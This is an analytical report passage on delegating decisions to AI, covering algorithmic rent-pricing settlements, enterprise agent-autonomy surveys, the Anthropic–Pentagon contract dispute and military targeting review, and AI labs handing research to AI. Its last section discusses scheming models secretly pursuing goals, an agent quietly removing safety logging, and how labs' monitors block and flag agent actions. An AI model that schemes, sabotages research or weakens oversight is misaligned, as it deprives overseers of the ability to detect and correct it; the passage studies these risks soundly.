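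Greystar, the largest landlord in the country, and 25 other property companies also agreed in October 2025 to pay more than $141 million to end a class action by tenants. Greystar and several others settled with the Justice Department as well (MassLandlords' *RealPage, Greystar, Other Landlords Agree to Settlement in DOJ Antitrust Lawsuit*). The court issued its final judgment on the landlord LivCor around the start of July 2026 (Mealey's *Final Judgment Entered As To LivCor In Rental Market Software Antitrust Dispute* (2026)).

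People disagree about how much tenants gained. Gail Slater, then head of the department's antitrust division, called the RealPage deal "as good as any relief we would get". A critic quoted in Common Dreams' *'Terrible for Renters'* said it "gives a green light to algorithmic price-fixing across the economy." Taft, a law firm that advises landlords, partly agreed with the critic. Its *RealPage, DOJ, and the New "Rules" of Algorithmic Rent Pricing* told landlords they could carry on mostly as before. The deal changes what information about competitors the software may use, but landlords can still let it recommend every rent, and the settlement doesn't require anyone to think harder before accepting a recommendation.

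### Complaints about prices, not about missing humans

Of the four cases, only RealPage's led to wide public pressure over the software, and it was also the one where households felt a clear loss. This fits the idea that delegation goes unchallenged until it hurts ordinary people, but four cases cannot prove it. It may matter more that prosecutors believed the landlords had broken the law by sharing private data. If steelmakers had used similar software to raise prices for carmakers, the carmakers could have sued too, and they can afford better lawyers than most tenants can.

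Affecting households is not enough by itself to provoke public opposition either. Amazon's software affects what millions of people pay and whether a product is in stock, yet few shoppers have asked for retail managers to make those decisions again. For most families, rent is a far larger bill than anything they buy from Amazon, and moving to escape an increase is expensive. Once reporters had covered the story, tenants also had a simple account of who had harmed them and how.

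The RealPage complaint was about collusion and price. Landlords who agreed on rents in person, without software, would have faced the same charge. One of the algorithm's developers did compare the software with people, telling ProPublica that leasing agents had "too much empathy". Many tenants would presumably prefer an agent with some empathy, and might say so in a survey like Rutgers'. But neither the federal settlement nor the arguments over it dealt with that preference. The case therefore does little to show legitimacy demand, though it is good evidence that the public can punish harmful software.

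Google advertised its cooling system, so the public was fairly likely to hear about it, but there was almost no chance that anyone would blame the company for it. The business press covered Walmart's chatbot within a couple of years. These companies avoided blame because the people who read about the systems either approved or did not care, rather than because the systems were secret.

Walmart behaves differently toward shoppers than toward suppliers. In October 2026, while Amazon was advertising discounts, Walmart was explaining why shoppers need not worry about how it sets prices, according to PYMNTS's *Walmart Defends Its Pricing as Amazon Kicks Off Holiday Sales* (2026). Two weeks later, Walmart announced a way for customers to shop through AI assistants and promised them transparency and control in *Making It Possible for Agents to Shop on Behalf of Customers* (2026). It is easier for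 a customer who distrusts Walmart to shop elsewhere than for a supplier that sells Walmart most of its output to leave.

### Why suppliers and employees have little power

Suppliers and employees often know that software made a decision and may dislike it, but they usually have no way to penalize the company for it.

Suppose a firm sells Walmart $50,000 of shopping carts a year and the chatbot bargains the price down by 1.5%. The firm loses $750, less than a good lawyer would charge for an hour or two. If Walmart makes the same saving on 2,000 such contracts, it gains $1.5 million. Each supplier negotiates alone, over terms that its competitors do not see, and a supplier that walks out may lose the contract to one of them, whereas England's pupils had no reason to fear that protesting would help a rival.

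Suppliers have some influence when a buyer needs them. More than a third of those in Walmart's pilot did not reach a deal. A Thunderbird School of Global Management teaching case on Walmart and Maersk reports that the companies found it hard to maintain supplier relationships while automating. PYMNTS's *Procurement Teams Use AI to Reach Deals Humans Can't* describes a study of more than 180,000 negotiations between AI agents, in which other agents routinely walked away from one designed to be ruthless. This pressure can make a company's software more polite or generous, but it gives the company no reason to put a person back in charge if suppliers are happy with the terms.

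Employees are in an even weaker position when the decision is about their own work. A manager who objects to the software is often protecting a job, or can appear to be. The employer can also wait for the staff who remember making the decision themselves to leave. Strikes and resignations work when the company can't run without the people involved, but it depends on them less with each task the software takes over. Employees' greatest power may be their ability to talk to reporters. Former staff provided much of what the public knows about RealPage, Cigna and Amazon.

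### How much companies let AI agents do

Walmart, Amazon, Google and RealPage all started with software built for one task. Companies are now trying AI agents, which use a language model to carry out multi-step tasks and can use ordinary office software. An agent could in principle find a supplier, negotiate the contract, place the order and pay for it.

In 2025 most companies limited how long such agents could work without a human. For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) surveyed the builders of 86 agents in real use or in pilots, and interviewed 20 teams. In 68% of the systems, the agent took at most ten steps before a human intervened. The builders named reliability as their biggest problem. Some interviewees said they used agents inside the company first, because mistakes there did less harm and staff could catch them. This is sensible engineering, but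 it means that companies first delegate where the public is least able to see.

The sample leaned towards the researchers' own contacts, and agents have improved a great deal since the study ended in November 2025. Surveys from 2026 are more current but harder to reconcile with one another. *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes very cautious firms, while *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes firms that use AI much more freely. *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) covers changes to software already in use. The research firm Oxford Economics ran two further surveys with the consultancies EY and IBM, reported in EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* and *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions*.

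| Survey | Who answered | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| PYMNTS, July 2026 | Firms in several industries | Every wholesaler, 90% of retailers and 85% of construction firms let agents look things up but not act |
| Plumb, August 2026 | Organisations that use autonomous agents | 56% let some changes go live after automated checks alone, or plan to within a year |
| Pogorelec, November 2026 | 3,600 decision-makers | Over half said their AI can act on its own |
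| EY survey in EconoTimes, December 2026 | 1,754 business and government leaders | 41% let agents make or approve important business decisions; 6% could monitor and correct most or all of their agents |
| IBM survey in EconoTimes, April to June 2026 | 1,667 senior executives | 48% said agents act across workflows; 75% reported delays from governance, risk or compliance |

Much of the disagreement between the surveys probably comes from differences in what they asked. A company whose AI sorts incoming email can truthfully say both that its AI acts on its own and that no agent may place an order. Some of the figures also seem unreliable. The 56% figure in Plumb's article was 75% one month earlier. Companies do not rebuild their approval systems that fast, so the two waves probably reached different kinds of respondents. EY and IBM sell advice on managing AI, so they benefit when executives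 worry about a lack of control.

A large minority of big organisations already seem to let agents make some consequential decisions, and far fewer seem able to watch all of their agents closely. Purchasing looks less advanced than the Walmart case suggests. The consultancy EFESO's *AI in Procurement*, which summarises interviews with 50 European heads of purchasing, finds that most companies are still experimenting.

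IBM also found that three quarters of the executives had seen AI projects held up by governance, risk or compliance, which usually means by colleagues in their own company. These colleagues worry about errors, security and breaking the law. EY (2026) lists damage to reputation among the growing risks too, so public pressure may have some influence even here. But a company can protect its reputation by preventing embarrassing mistakes, whether or not a person makes the decisions.

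If companies keep people involved mainly because agents are unreliable, they will probably involve them less as agents improve. There is some evidence of this among programmers, who adopted agents early. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined how customers used its Claude models in late 2025 and early 2026. New users of its coding agent let it work without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and people who had used it for 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users had moved from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in, and they interrupted it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for new users.

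In a wider sample of nearly a million agent actions, 73% appeared to involve a human in some way, and only 0.8% looked irreversible. Claude did the classifying, though, and about half of the actions were in software engineering, where mistakes are often easy to undo. Human involvement was lower for complex tasks (67%) than for the simplest ones (87%). Approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. A purchasing department that lets an agent run a whole negotiation will have the same problem, and its suppliers probably can't insist that a person check each offer.

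## Military use of AI and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In a February 2026 poll, published in ITIF's *Most Americans Say Tech Companies Should Be Allowed to Set AI Limits* (2026), 79% of US adults said that a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. Armed forces make most decisions about lethal force in secret, and the EU's AI Act excludes military systems, so people who want human control may have no way to find out whether it exists.

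In 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, clashed with Anthropic, one of its AI suppliers, over how it could use the company's software. The dispute made the wording of military AI contracts a public matter, but it revealed much less about how the military uses AI.

### Two limits and a deadline

Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude, has supplied American defence and intelligence agencies since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence but prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon accepted both limits for some time. It gave Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18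 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it awarded the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon began to discuss a wider rollout of Claude, and the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails that Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake might cause. On surveillance, he argued that AI makes things possible that existing law was not written to address. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the demand a general rule by ordering officials to put an "any lawful use" clause into every Pentagon contract for AI.

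Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but said that the Pentagon had other suppliers who would never hold a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would declare the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might spy on or sabotage the government. He might instead invoke the Defense Production Act, which can compel a company to supply what national security needs. The two threats seem inconsistent, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous for the government to use and the second that the government needs it.

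Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, a little over an hour before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, and on 3 March he signed a formal designation.

### Two laws and two courts

Hegseth relied on two laws, one on defence purchasing and the other a broader 2018 law on procurement security. Challenges under the 2018 law go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, so Anthropic filed two cases on 9 March.

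Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked the government's measures on 26 March. Her order explicitly left the Pentagon free to move to other suppliers (Lin, 2026). On 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims, finding that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for criticising them. By then the government no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into systems already in use, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. While officials were calling Anthropic a threat, they kept negotiating with it and told it that the two sides were "very close".

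The appeals court decided the other case for the Pentagon on 25 September, by two votes to one. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) explains that much depended on the word "manipulate" in the 2018 law, which covers the risk that any person may manipulate a product to deny its function. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it shapes how the model behaves, however good its intentions. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. Because "manipulate" appears in a list with words like "sabotage", she took it to mean deceptive acts, not a restriction that a supplier states openly in its contract.

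The judges also disagreed with Lin about motive, at least in their own case. They held that the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for rejecting a contract term the Pentagon considered essential, not for supporting AI regulation.

In late 2026, one designation is void and the other stands. Anthropic asked the full appeals court for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since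 2018.

Even if Anthropic wins the dispute, the Pentagon might not return to using Claude. In September the Pentagon expected to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (2026).

### What the other suppliers signed

In July 2025, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI signed Pentagon agreements of the same size as Anthropic's. On the night of Trump's order, OpenAI announced that it would also supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

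The contract extracts that OpenAI published allow the Pentagon to use its models for "all lawful purposes". They bar the models from directing autonomous weapons on their own where law or department policy requires human control. This restriction forbids only what other rules already forbid, though OpenAI presented it as a firm limit and said that the contract holds the Pentagon to the laws and policies in force when the two parties signed it. Anthropic had asked for a prohibition that would apply even where no law applied.

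The deal soon drew a backlash against OpenAI. Some users deleted ChatGPT, and on 6 March protesters set up mock killer robots in front of the Capitol. Within days of the announcement, OpenAI had added language saying that the Pentagon would not intentionally use OpenAI's models for domestic surveillance of Americans. Public pressure changed the document quickly, but outsiders cannot tell whether it changed anything else.

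Google reached a similar arrangement in April, according to the technology news site The Information. The contract reportedly lets the Pentagon use Google's AI system for any lawful government purpose. It also says the Pentagon should not use the system for mass domestic surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto a lawful operation.

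### Who should set the limits

Trump wrote that decisions about how the military fights belong to the commander-in-chief. The day before, Amodei had accepted in a statement that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But they disagreed about whether a supplier may rule out particular uses of its product in advance.

The Pentagon's best argument is that the president and Congress should make the rules on war and surveillance because voters elect them and can remove them, whereas nobody elected Amodei. If an army must follow its supplier's terms, the supplier's ethics in effect become law without a legislature passing them. One Republican in a poll compared Anthropic to a fork maker who forbids customers to eat right-handed. People who like Anthropic's two limits might think differently about a company that refused to let its software help defend an ally.

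Another argument is practical: a model that has learned to avoid certain tasks may refuse at a bad moment. The appeals court took this seriously, writing of the "deeply sobering prospect" that over-constrained models might shut down and make operations fail, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic says it has no remote switch, but it trains each new version of Claude, and the Pentagon can't keep using an old one forever. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026), writing for a think tank close to Trump, says a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but objects to a critical supplier staying in the contract while reserving control over lawful uses.

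Anthropic replies that it knows where its product fails. A manufacturer that thinks its brakes are unfit for lorries can decline to sell them for that use, and the customer can buy other brakes. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier. Anthropic went to court over the penalty, which affected far more than one contract and, by the company's account, cost it billions of dollars in business.

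The Pentagon has the stronger case about who should make the rules. A company's terms are a poor substitute for legislation because they last only until a rival offers to do without them, and in this case a rival did so in about a day. But the democratic argument depends on voters and legislators being able to learn what the military does with AI and object to it. Congress could also write the two limits into law, but it has shown more interest in protecting suppliers. A defence bill in July included a ban on designating American companies as supply-chain risks for declining contract terms, according to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026).

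### The polls

Pollsters asked about military AI three times in the weeks around the deadline. Morning Consult, a polling company, ran a survey for ITIF, a technology policy think tank, two days before the deadline. It ran another for Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, and Rocco described that survey in *Three-Quarters of Americans Support Limits on AI Surveillance, Autonomous Weapons* (2026). The third was Change Research's *Voter Views on AI Companies and Military Use* (2026).

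| Poll | Dates in 2026 | Who answered | Sponsor | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ITIF | 25 February | 1,976 US adults | ITIF | 79% want a person to have the last word whenever the military uses lethal force |
| Rocco | 6 to 8 March | 2,200 US adults | ARI | 75% agree that decisions about lethal force in war should involve "meaningful human judgment" and not be left entirely to AI |
| Change Research | 8 to 12 March | 1,541 registered voters | None named | 47% side with Anthropic and 31% with Hegseth and the Pentagon |

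ARI was not neutral, since its president had just signed a letter asking Congress to investigate the designation. But its result is close to ITIF's, so ARI's sponsorship probably had little effect on the result.

People answer these questions about as firmly as they answer questions about loans and parole. In the ITIF poll, 81% of both Democrats and Republicans wanted a human to make the final decision. Neither published summary mentions a drawback of requiring this, such as reacting too slowly to an incoming missile. Part of the demand may be temporary, because 75% in the ITIF poll said that AI is *not yet* reliable enough for life-or-death decisions without human oversight. Only 21% wanted the United States to develop and deploy AI-controlled weapons, though 71% agreed that it should at least research and develop them to understand the technology and defend against enemies who might use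 them.

The agreement between Democrats and Republicans disappeared once pollsters named the people involved. In the Change Research survey, 78% of Democrats sided with Anthropic and 4% with Hegseth, while 62% of Republicans sided with Hegseth and 14% with Anthropic. This split matters more for public pressure than the national average does, because a Republican administration mainly fears losing Republican voters, and most of them took its side.

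Most people also knew little about the dispute. In late February, 56% of ITIF's respondents had heard "not much" or "nothing at all" about it. Among those who knew of it, 50% saw penalising Anthropic as government overreach and 35% saw it as necessary for national security. Change Research described the dispute to voters before asking which side they supported. According to its own summary, it told them that Anthropic's rules were there to prevent misuse and that Hegseth wanted unconditional support for national defence. This wording probably helped Anthropic a little.

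When ITIF's pollsters asked people whom they trusted most with decisions about AI, only 14% chose AI companies, the same share as chose the military. An independent scientific or ethics board drew the most support, at 22%, and a quarter were not sure.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The phrase "all lawful uses" matters for autonomous weapons because no American law requires a human to approve each attack. The main rule is a Pentagon policy from 2012, revised in 2023, called *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Directive 3000.09). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

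The directive does not define "appropriate". American officials have explained that the right level of human judgment depends on the weapon and the situation, and that judgment need not mean manual control. For example, a commander might pick an area and a two-hour period and release a drone that finds and attacks vehicles there by itself. This could well satisfy the directive, because the commander has used judgment about where, when and why to use force. It would not satisfy the 79% who want a human to make the final decision every time, though the Pentagon could still truthfully tell them that it requires human judgment.

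The directive requires the people who build autonomous weapons to test them in realistic conditions, and senior officials must approve most new ones before development and again before use. Some systems are exempt from this senior review, including those that defend ships and bases against sudden missile attacks under an operator's supervision. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review when the military need is urgent. Because the directive is a department policy, the Pentagon can rewrite it without a vote in Congress.

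The directive is public, but the Pentagon does not routinely publish which weapons its officials have reviewed, what level of judgment they considered appropriate, or how long an operator has to stop an attack. A law from December 2024 requires yearly reports to the congressional defence committees on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons. The committees may therefore know a good deal that they can't tell voters.

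### What outsiders can check

Even Anthropic could not see whether the Pentagon respected Anthropic's two limits. The court in San Francisco found that the limits were only written terms, that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them, and that it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The version of Claude for national security customers gave each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores. Even if Anthropic had won the argument in February and kept the clause against autonomous warfare in the contract, it would have had to trust the Pentagon to comply.

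Asking how the military used its technology was also risky for Anthropic. After American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, on 3 January 2026, the press reported that Anthropic had raised concerns with Palantir, a defence contractor, about its technology's part in the operation. Anthropic suggested this was a misunderstanding. But a Pentagon memorandum justifying the designation cited an Anthropic executive's questions to a contractor about a sensitive operation abroad, and said they raised doubts about whether the company might disable its software. A supplier can be a useful specialist overseer because it knows the product and hears things from other contractors, but other suppliers who read the memorandum will probably ask fewer questions.

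Journalists can obtain contracts, but it takes effort. The news site The Intercept had to sue under the Freedom of Information Act to get more than 400 pages about the Pentagon's deals with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and many of the pages are heavily redacted (Biddle, 2026, *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*).

One of those documents asked OpenAI for a model with "minimal refusal rates", meaning that it should almost never refuse a military request. OpenAI says that it rejected this language and that the signed contract does not contain it. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that The Intercept had requested only final documents and that none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that this one was the signed version, then hours later told the reporters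 to disregard the confirmation. OpenAI may well be right, but The Intercept could not establish what the contract said even with a lawsuit, a lawyer's answer and the document itself, and a decision to fire a weapon is far harder to check than a contract.

### Lavender and the 20-second review

The best-known account of how soldiers review an AI system's targets comes from six Israeli intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the journalist Yuval Abraham. +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call published his article, *'Lavender': The AI machine directing Israel's bombing spree in Gaza*, in April 2024. The officers described a system called Lavender that scored people in Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group. Early in the war, it had marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants.

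According to these officers, the army checked a sample of several hundred names about two weeks into the war and found that Lavender was right about 90% of the time. It then allowed staff to adopt the system's lists without examining the intelligence behind each name. One officer spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and described the human role as a "rubber stamp". At that speed, one officer could review all 37,000 names in about five working weeks. If the error rate held, about 3,700 of the names would be wrong.

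The Israeli army denied the central claims, saying that it does not use AI to identify terrorist operatives or to predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said that analysts must independently examine every target and confirm that it is lawful to attack. Six people may not be typical of a large organisation, though their accounts agreed in detail and they had little to gain by incriminating themselves. Both sides say that a person approved the targets, but they disagree about how much that person looked at. Outsiders cannot settle this, because only the army's own records could show it.

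If the officers are right, they were reviewers in name only, like the Cigna doctors who spent 1.2 seconds on a claim. In both cases the public learned the review time from insiders, and no inspector or published report had revealed it.

Lavender also shows how narrow the American dispute was. The system recommended names, an officer approved them and a pilot dropped the bomb, so no weapon chose its own target. Directive 3000.09 requires senior review only for weapons that select targets by themselves, and Anthropic's prohibition of lethal autonomous warfare probably would not have applied either. A military could comply with both rules even if its officers spent only 20 seconds reviewing each name.

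### Whether exposure changed what armies do

The clearest effects of public exposure in the American case are that OpenAI reworded its contract and the Pentagon replaced Anthropic with companies that would accept its terms. No public evidence suggests that American commanders now review targets more or less carefully than they did in January.

Abraham's sources said that the Israeli army had stopped producing large numbers of low-ranking targets to bomb in their homes, partly because of pressure from the United States, an ally that supplied weapons and could ask questions in private. By their account this happened before the article appeared, so the article did not cause the change. The one good example of publicity directly changing practice began in August 2025, when the Guardian and its partners revealed that an Israeli intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls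 on Microsoft's servers. The next month Microsoft cut off some of the unit's cloud and AI services.

Microsoft could do that because its terms forbade mass surveillance of civilians and it was willing to enforce them. The Pentagon wrote its "all lawful uses" clause to stop suppliers from imposing such limits. If every supplier accepts the clause, a future leak about American targeting could embarrass a company without giving it contractual grounds to withdraw.

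International rules on autonomous weapons are developing slowly. On 21 November 2026, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start drafting them after 13 years of discussion, as The Science Diplomat (2026) reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to produce a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States had proposed taking five years to reach a non-binding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

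The Pentagon is setting up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its drone programmes together, and an internal memo of 30 November sets a target of 1 October 2027 for it to begin operating, according to DefenseScoop's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). That is about a year before the experts in Geneva are due to finish their text, which will also have to deal with verification. Verification is harder for software than for missiles or warships, because a drone that waits for an operator's approval can look exactly like one that does not, and an army can switch between the two with a software update.

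## AI research delegated to AI inside the laboratories

Anthropic's model Claude now writes most of the company's code and does a growing share of the work of building its successors. OpenAI and Google have also handed much of their programming to AI. Armies, insurers and trading firms may later use the resulting models, but neither they nor the public has any part in the decisions that shape them.

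Companies can deploy a model internally for months before releasing it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect companies to keep a growing number of their most advanced systems in-house, possibly for as long as they use them.

### Why these decisions matter for control

A laboratory makes thousands of decisions before releasing a new model. Staff choose which experiments to run, what data the model learns from and what behaviour the training rewards. Programmers merge code changes into the shared version that everyone's work depends on. Others write tests for dangerous behaviour, watch training runs for faults and decide which actions by AI agents a monitoring program should block.

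A small technical decision can weaken a safeguard without anyone intending it. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to make a training run faster, and the agent removes a logging step that slows it down. The change passes every test, but the safety team loses the records it would have used to spot a model that cheats during training. If the new model then helps to train the next one, an unnoticed fault can carry over. The laboratory may not know which later models the fault affected, which would make it harder to put right than a fault in a bank's loan software, where the bank can correct the software and compensate the borrowers.

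Stix and colleagues, most of them from the research group Apollo Research, worry that a company might unknowingly use a scheming model, one that secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend, for AI research. The company might even use it in place of safety researchers. The work would give the model access to code and computing power, which it could use to pursue those goals while the company believed it was doing its job.

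Stix and colleagues also describe a danger that does not depend on the AI misbehaving. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company that automates their work can pull ahead of its rivals and use the lead to get further ahead. It would then have more reason to keep its best systems for itself. They fear that a company could gain enough power this way to disrupt democratic government before anyone outside noticed.

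Stix and colleagues acknowledged in April 2025 that the public knew very little about how laboratories used their own models, and much of their argument was a forecast. Part of that forecast has since come true. They quoted a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. That was too early, but about a year later AI was writing more than 80% of Anthropic's own code. The forecast that companies will withhold their best models is harder to judge. Anthropic's staff could use Claude Mythos Preview before outsiders could, but that delay is much milder than what Stix and colleagues had in mind.

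Many laboratories' safety policies have centred on testing a model before its release, which would do little about either danger. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, made this case in January 2025 in *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*. Manufacturers test cars and toys before selling them because the main danger is to the buyer, but METR argued that a powerful AI model can harm the public before its release. Thieves can steal a model as soon as it exists, and employees can misuse it. An AI agent can also pursue goals that nobody gave it, for instance by sabotaging research, while the company is still training it or using it internally. METR compared developing such models to working with dangerous pathogens, which requires strict security long before there is a product to sell.

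METR wanted models tested before release because this helps against misuse by criminals and other outside users. But it also asked laboratories to test models before using them widely inside the company, to monitor that use and to protect whistleblowers. It thought society probably would not want a few people to decide in secret how to use very powerful AI. That objection would apply equally if humans made every decision in the laboratory, so it only partly overlaps with the wish for a human to decide.

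### How much of the code AI writes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, gives an unusually detailed account of what the company has delegated to AI. As of May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged, up from the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic first released its coding agent. The company's leaders have put the figure at 90% or more, but they also count scripts and experimental code.

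The typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. Redwood Research, an AI safety group, had similarly argued in October 2025 that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of the code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of low-value code.

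Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generated 75% of the company's new code, up from 50% the previous autumn, and that engineers approved it (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*). The figure covers all of Google's new code, so the share in AI research could be higher or lower.

OpenAI instead measures how long its agents run. It reported in *Research acceleration* (2026) that by mid-August they were running for 3.1 working days for every day its research staff worked. An agent can run all day and achieve little, so this figure doesn't show how much the agents accomplished.

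Before Anthropic merges a code change, Claude automatically reviews it for bugs and security flaws. Anthropic tested this reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs. But Claude now also writes most of the code it reviews, and a model may overlook the same faults when reviewing code as when writing it. Engineers review code too, though Anthropic gives no figure for how much of it they read closely.

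### Choosing what to work on

A research director can decide a year's work in one sentence, and AI agents may then write a million lines of code to carry it out. So the share of code that AI writes is poor evidence of who makes the decisions.

OpenAI sorted its agents' output into six phases of AI research, from deciding what to work on to communicating the results, using a scheme from the research group Epoch AI. Between January and August 2026, agents did more of every kind of work, but high-level planning remained a minimal share of what they wrote. This is only weak evidence that people do the planning, because a plan takes few words. OpenAI also says that people set its research priorities, judge which ideas to pursue, and decide whether to scale up, pause or deploy a system.

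OpenAI's agents often needed help with longer tasks. Over the preceding six months, a person had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. OpenAI published newer figures in November in a follow-up also called *Research acceleration* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex programming tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model. OpenAI said that humans were still central to the work.

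Anthropic has tried to measure directly how much of its research its AI leads, and published the results in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The Chinese technology site IT之家 reports in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) that Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal records and had Claude study how staff did them. A separate Claude model then rated the AI's role.

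By August, Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. "Leading" means doing most of a task from a general instruction while a person only supervises. Claude did none of the work fully autonomously. The exact share is somewhat uncertain because one Claude model was rating another, but the ratings would have to be badly wrong to account for the whole rise.

Research also consists of many small decisions about what to try next, and Anthropic tested how well Claude makes them. It took 129 moments from work sessions between January and March 2026 in which a researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. It showed various Claude models the session up to that point and had them propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see the outcome of the session, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. The judge favored Anthropic's best model from November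 2025 51% of the time, and its best model from April 2026 64% of the time.

As Anthropic points out, this comparison favors the models, because the company deliberately picked moments where the researcher could have chosen better. On another 127 moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If a researcher's choices were split evenly between the two kinds, a model with win rates of 64% and 20% would win about 42% overall, so the researcher would still usually be the better guide. The improvement between November and April is more informative than the 64% itself, since both models faced the same moments.

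Agents have also run one safety project almost by themselves. Anthropic asked them whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one, which matters if people ever have to oversee AI more capable than themselves. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's performance alone and the strong model's performance when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week, while the agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing power.

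People chose the problem and the scoring method, and the agents designed every experiment. The result scored very high but did not transfer cleanly to models of the size that Anthropic sells, so Anthropic could not simply adopt the method. This is a good argument for leaving people to judge which results to trust. Anthropic says people still do this better than Claude, and are also better at choosing which problems matter and recognising when an approach is a dead end.

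But people can keep all of those choices and still lose track of the lower-level work. The agent that removed the logging step in the invented case did not choose a research problem or judge a result. One Anthropic employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore."

### Watching the agents

Anthropic uses software to monitor its agents because they take too many actions for people to follow. IT之家 reports that one system checks actions before the agents carry them out. In August 2026 it examined more than a billion decisions and blocked roughly one in 47,000. Another system reads records of what agents have already done. It flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look, and about 50 of these go to a person.

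If a careful reading took 20 minutes, the 50 transcripts would take about 17 hours. Reading all 100,000 would take more than 33,000 hours a week, the full-time work of over 800 people. The doctors at Cigna had their names on every refusal but no time to read the files. Anthropic's reviewers could have plenty of time for each transcript, but they see only the ones that software selects. Most of the other flagged transcripts may well be harmless, though people outside the company cannot check.

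| Decision | What AI does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Which experiments to run | Proposes next steps; designed every experiment in one Anthropic safety project | Set priorities and choose the problems |
| What goes into training data | Helps to generate and select data | Unclear from published figures |
| Which code to merge | Writes over 80% of merged code at Anthropic and checks proposed changes | Direct the work and review some of it |
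| How to test and monitor models | Watches training runs; blocks actions and flags transcripts | Read about 50 flagged transcripts a week at Anthropic |
| Whether to scale up, pause or release a model | Supplies some of the evidence | Decide |

### METR's study of four companies

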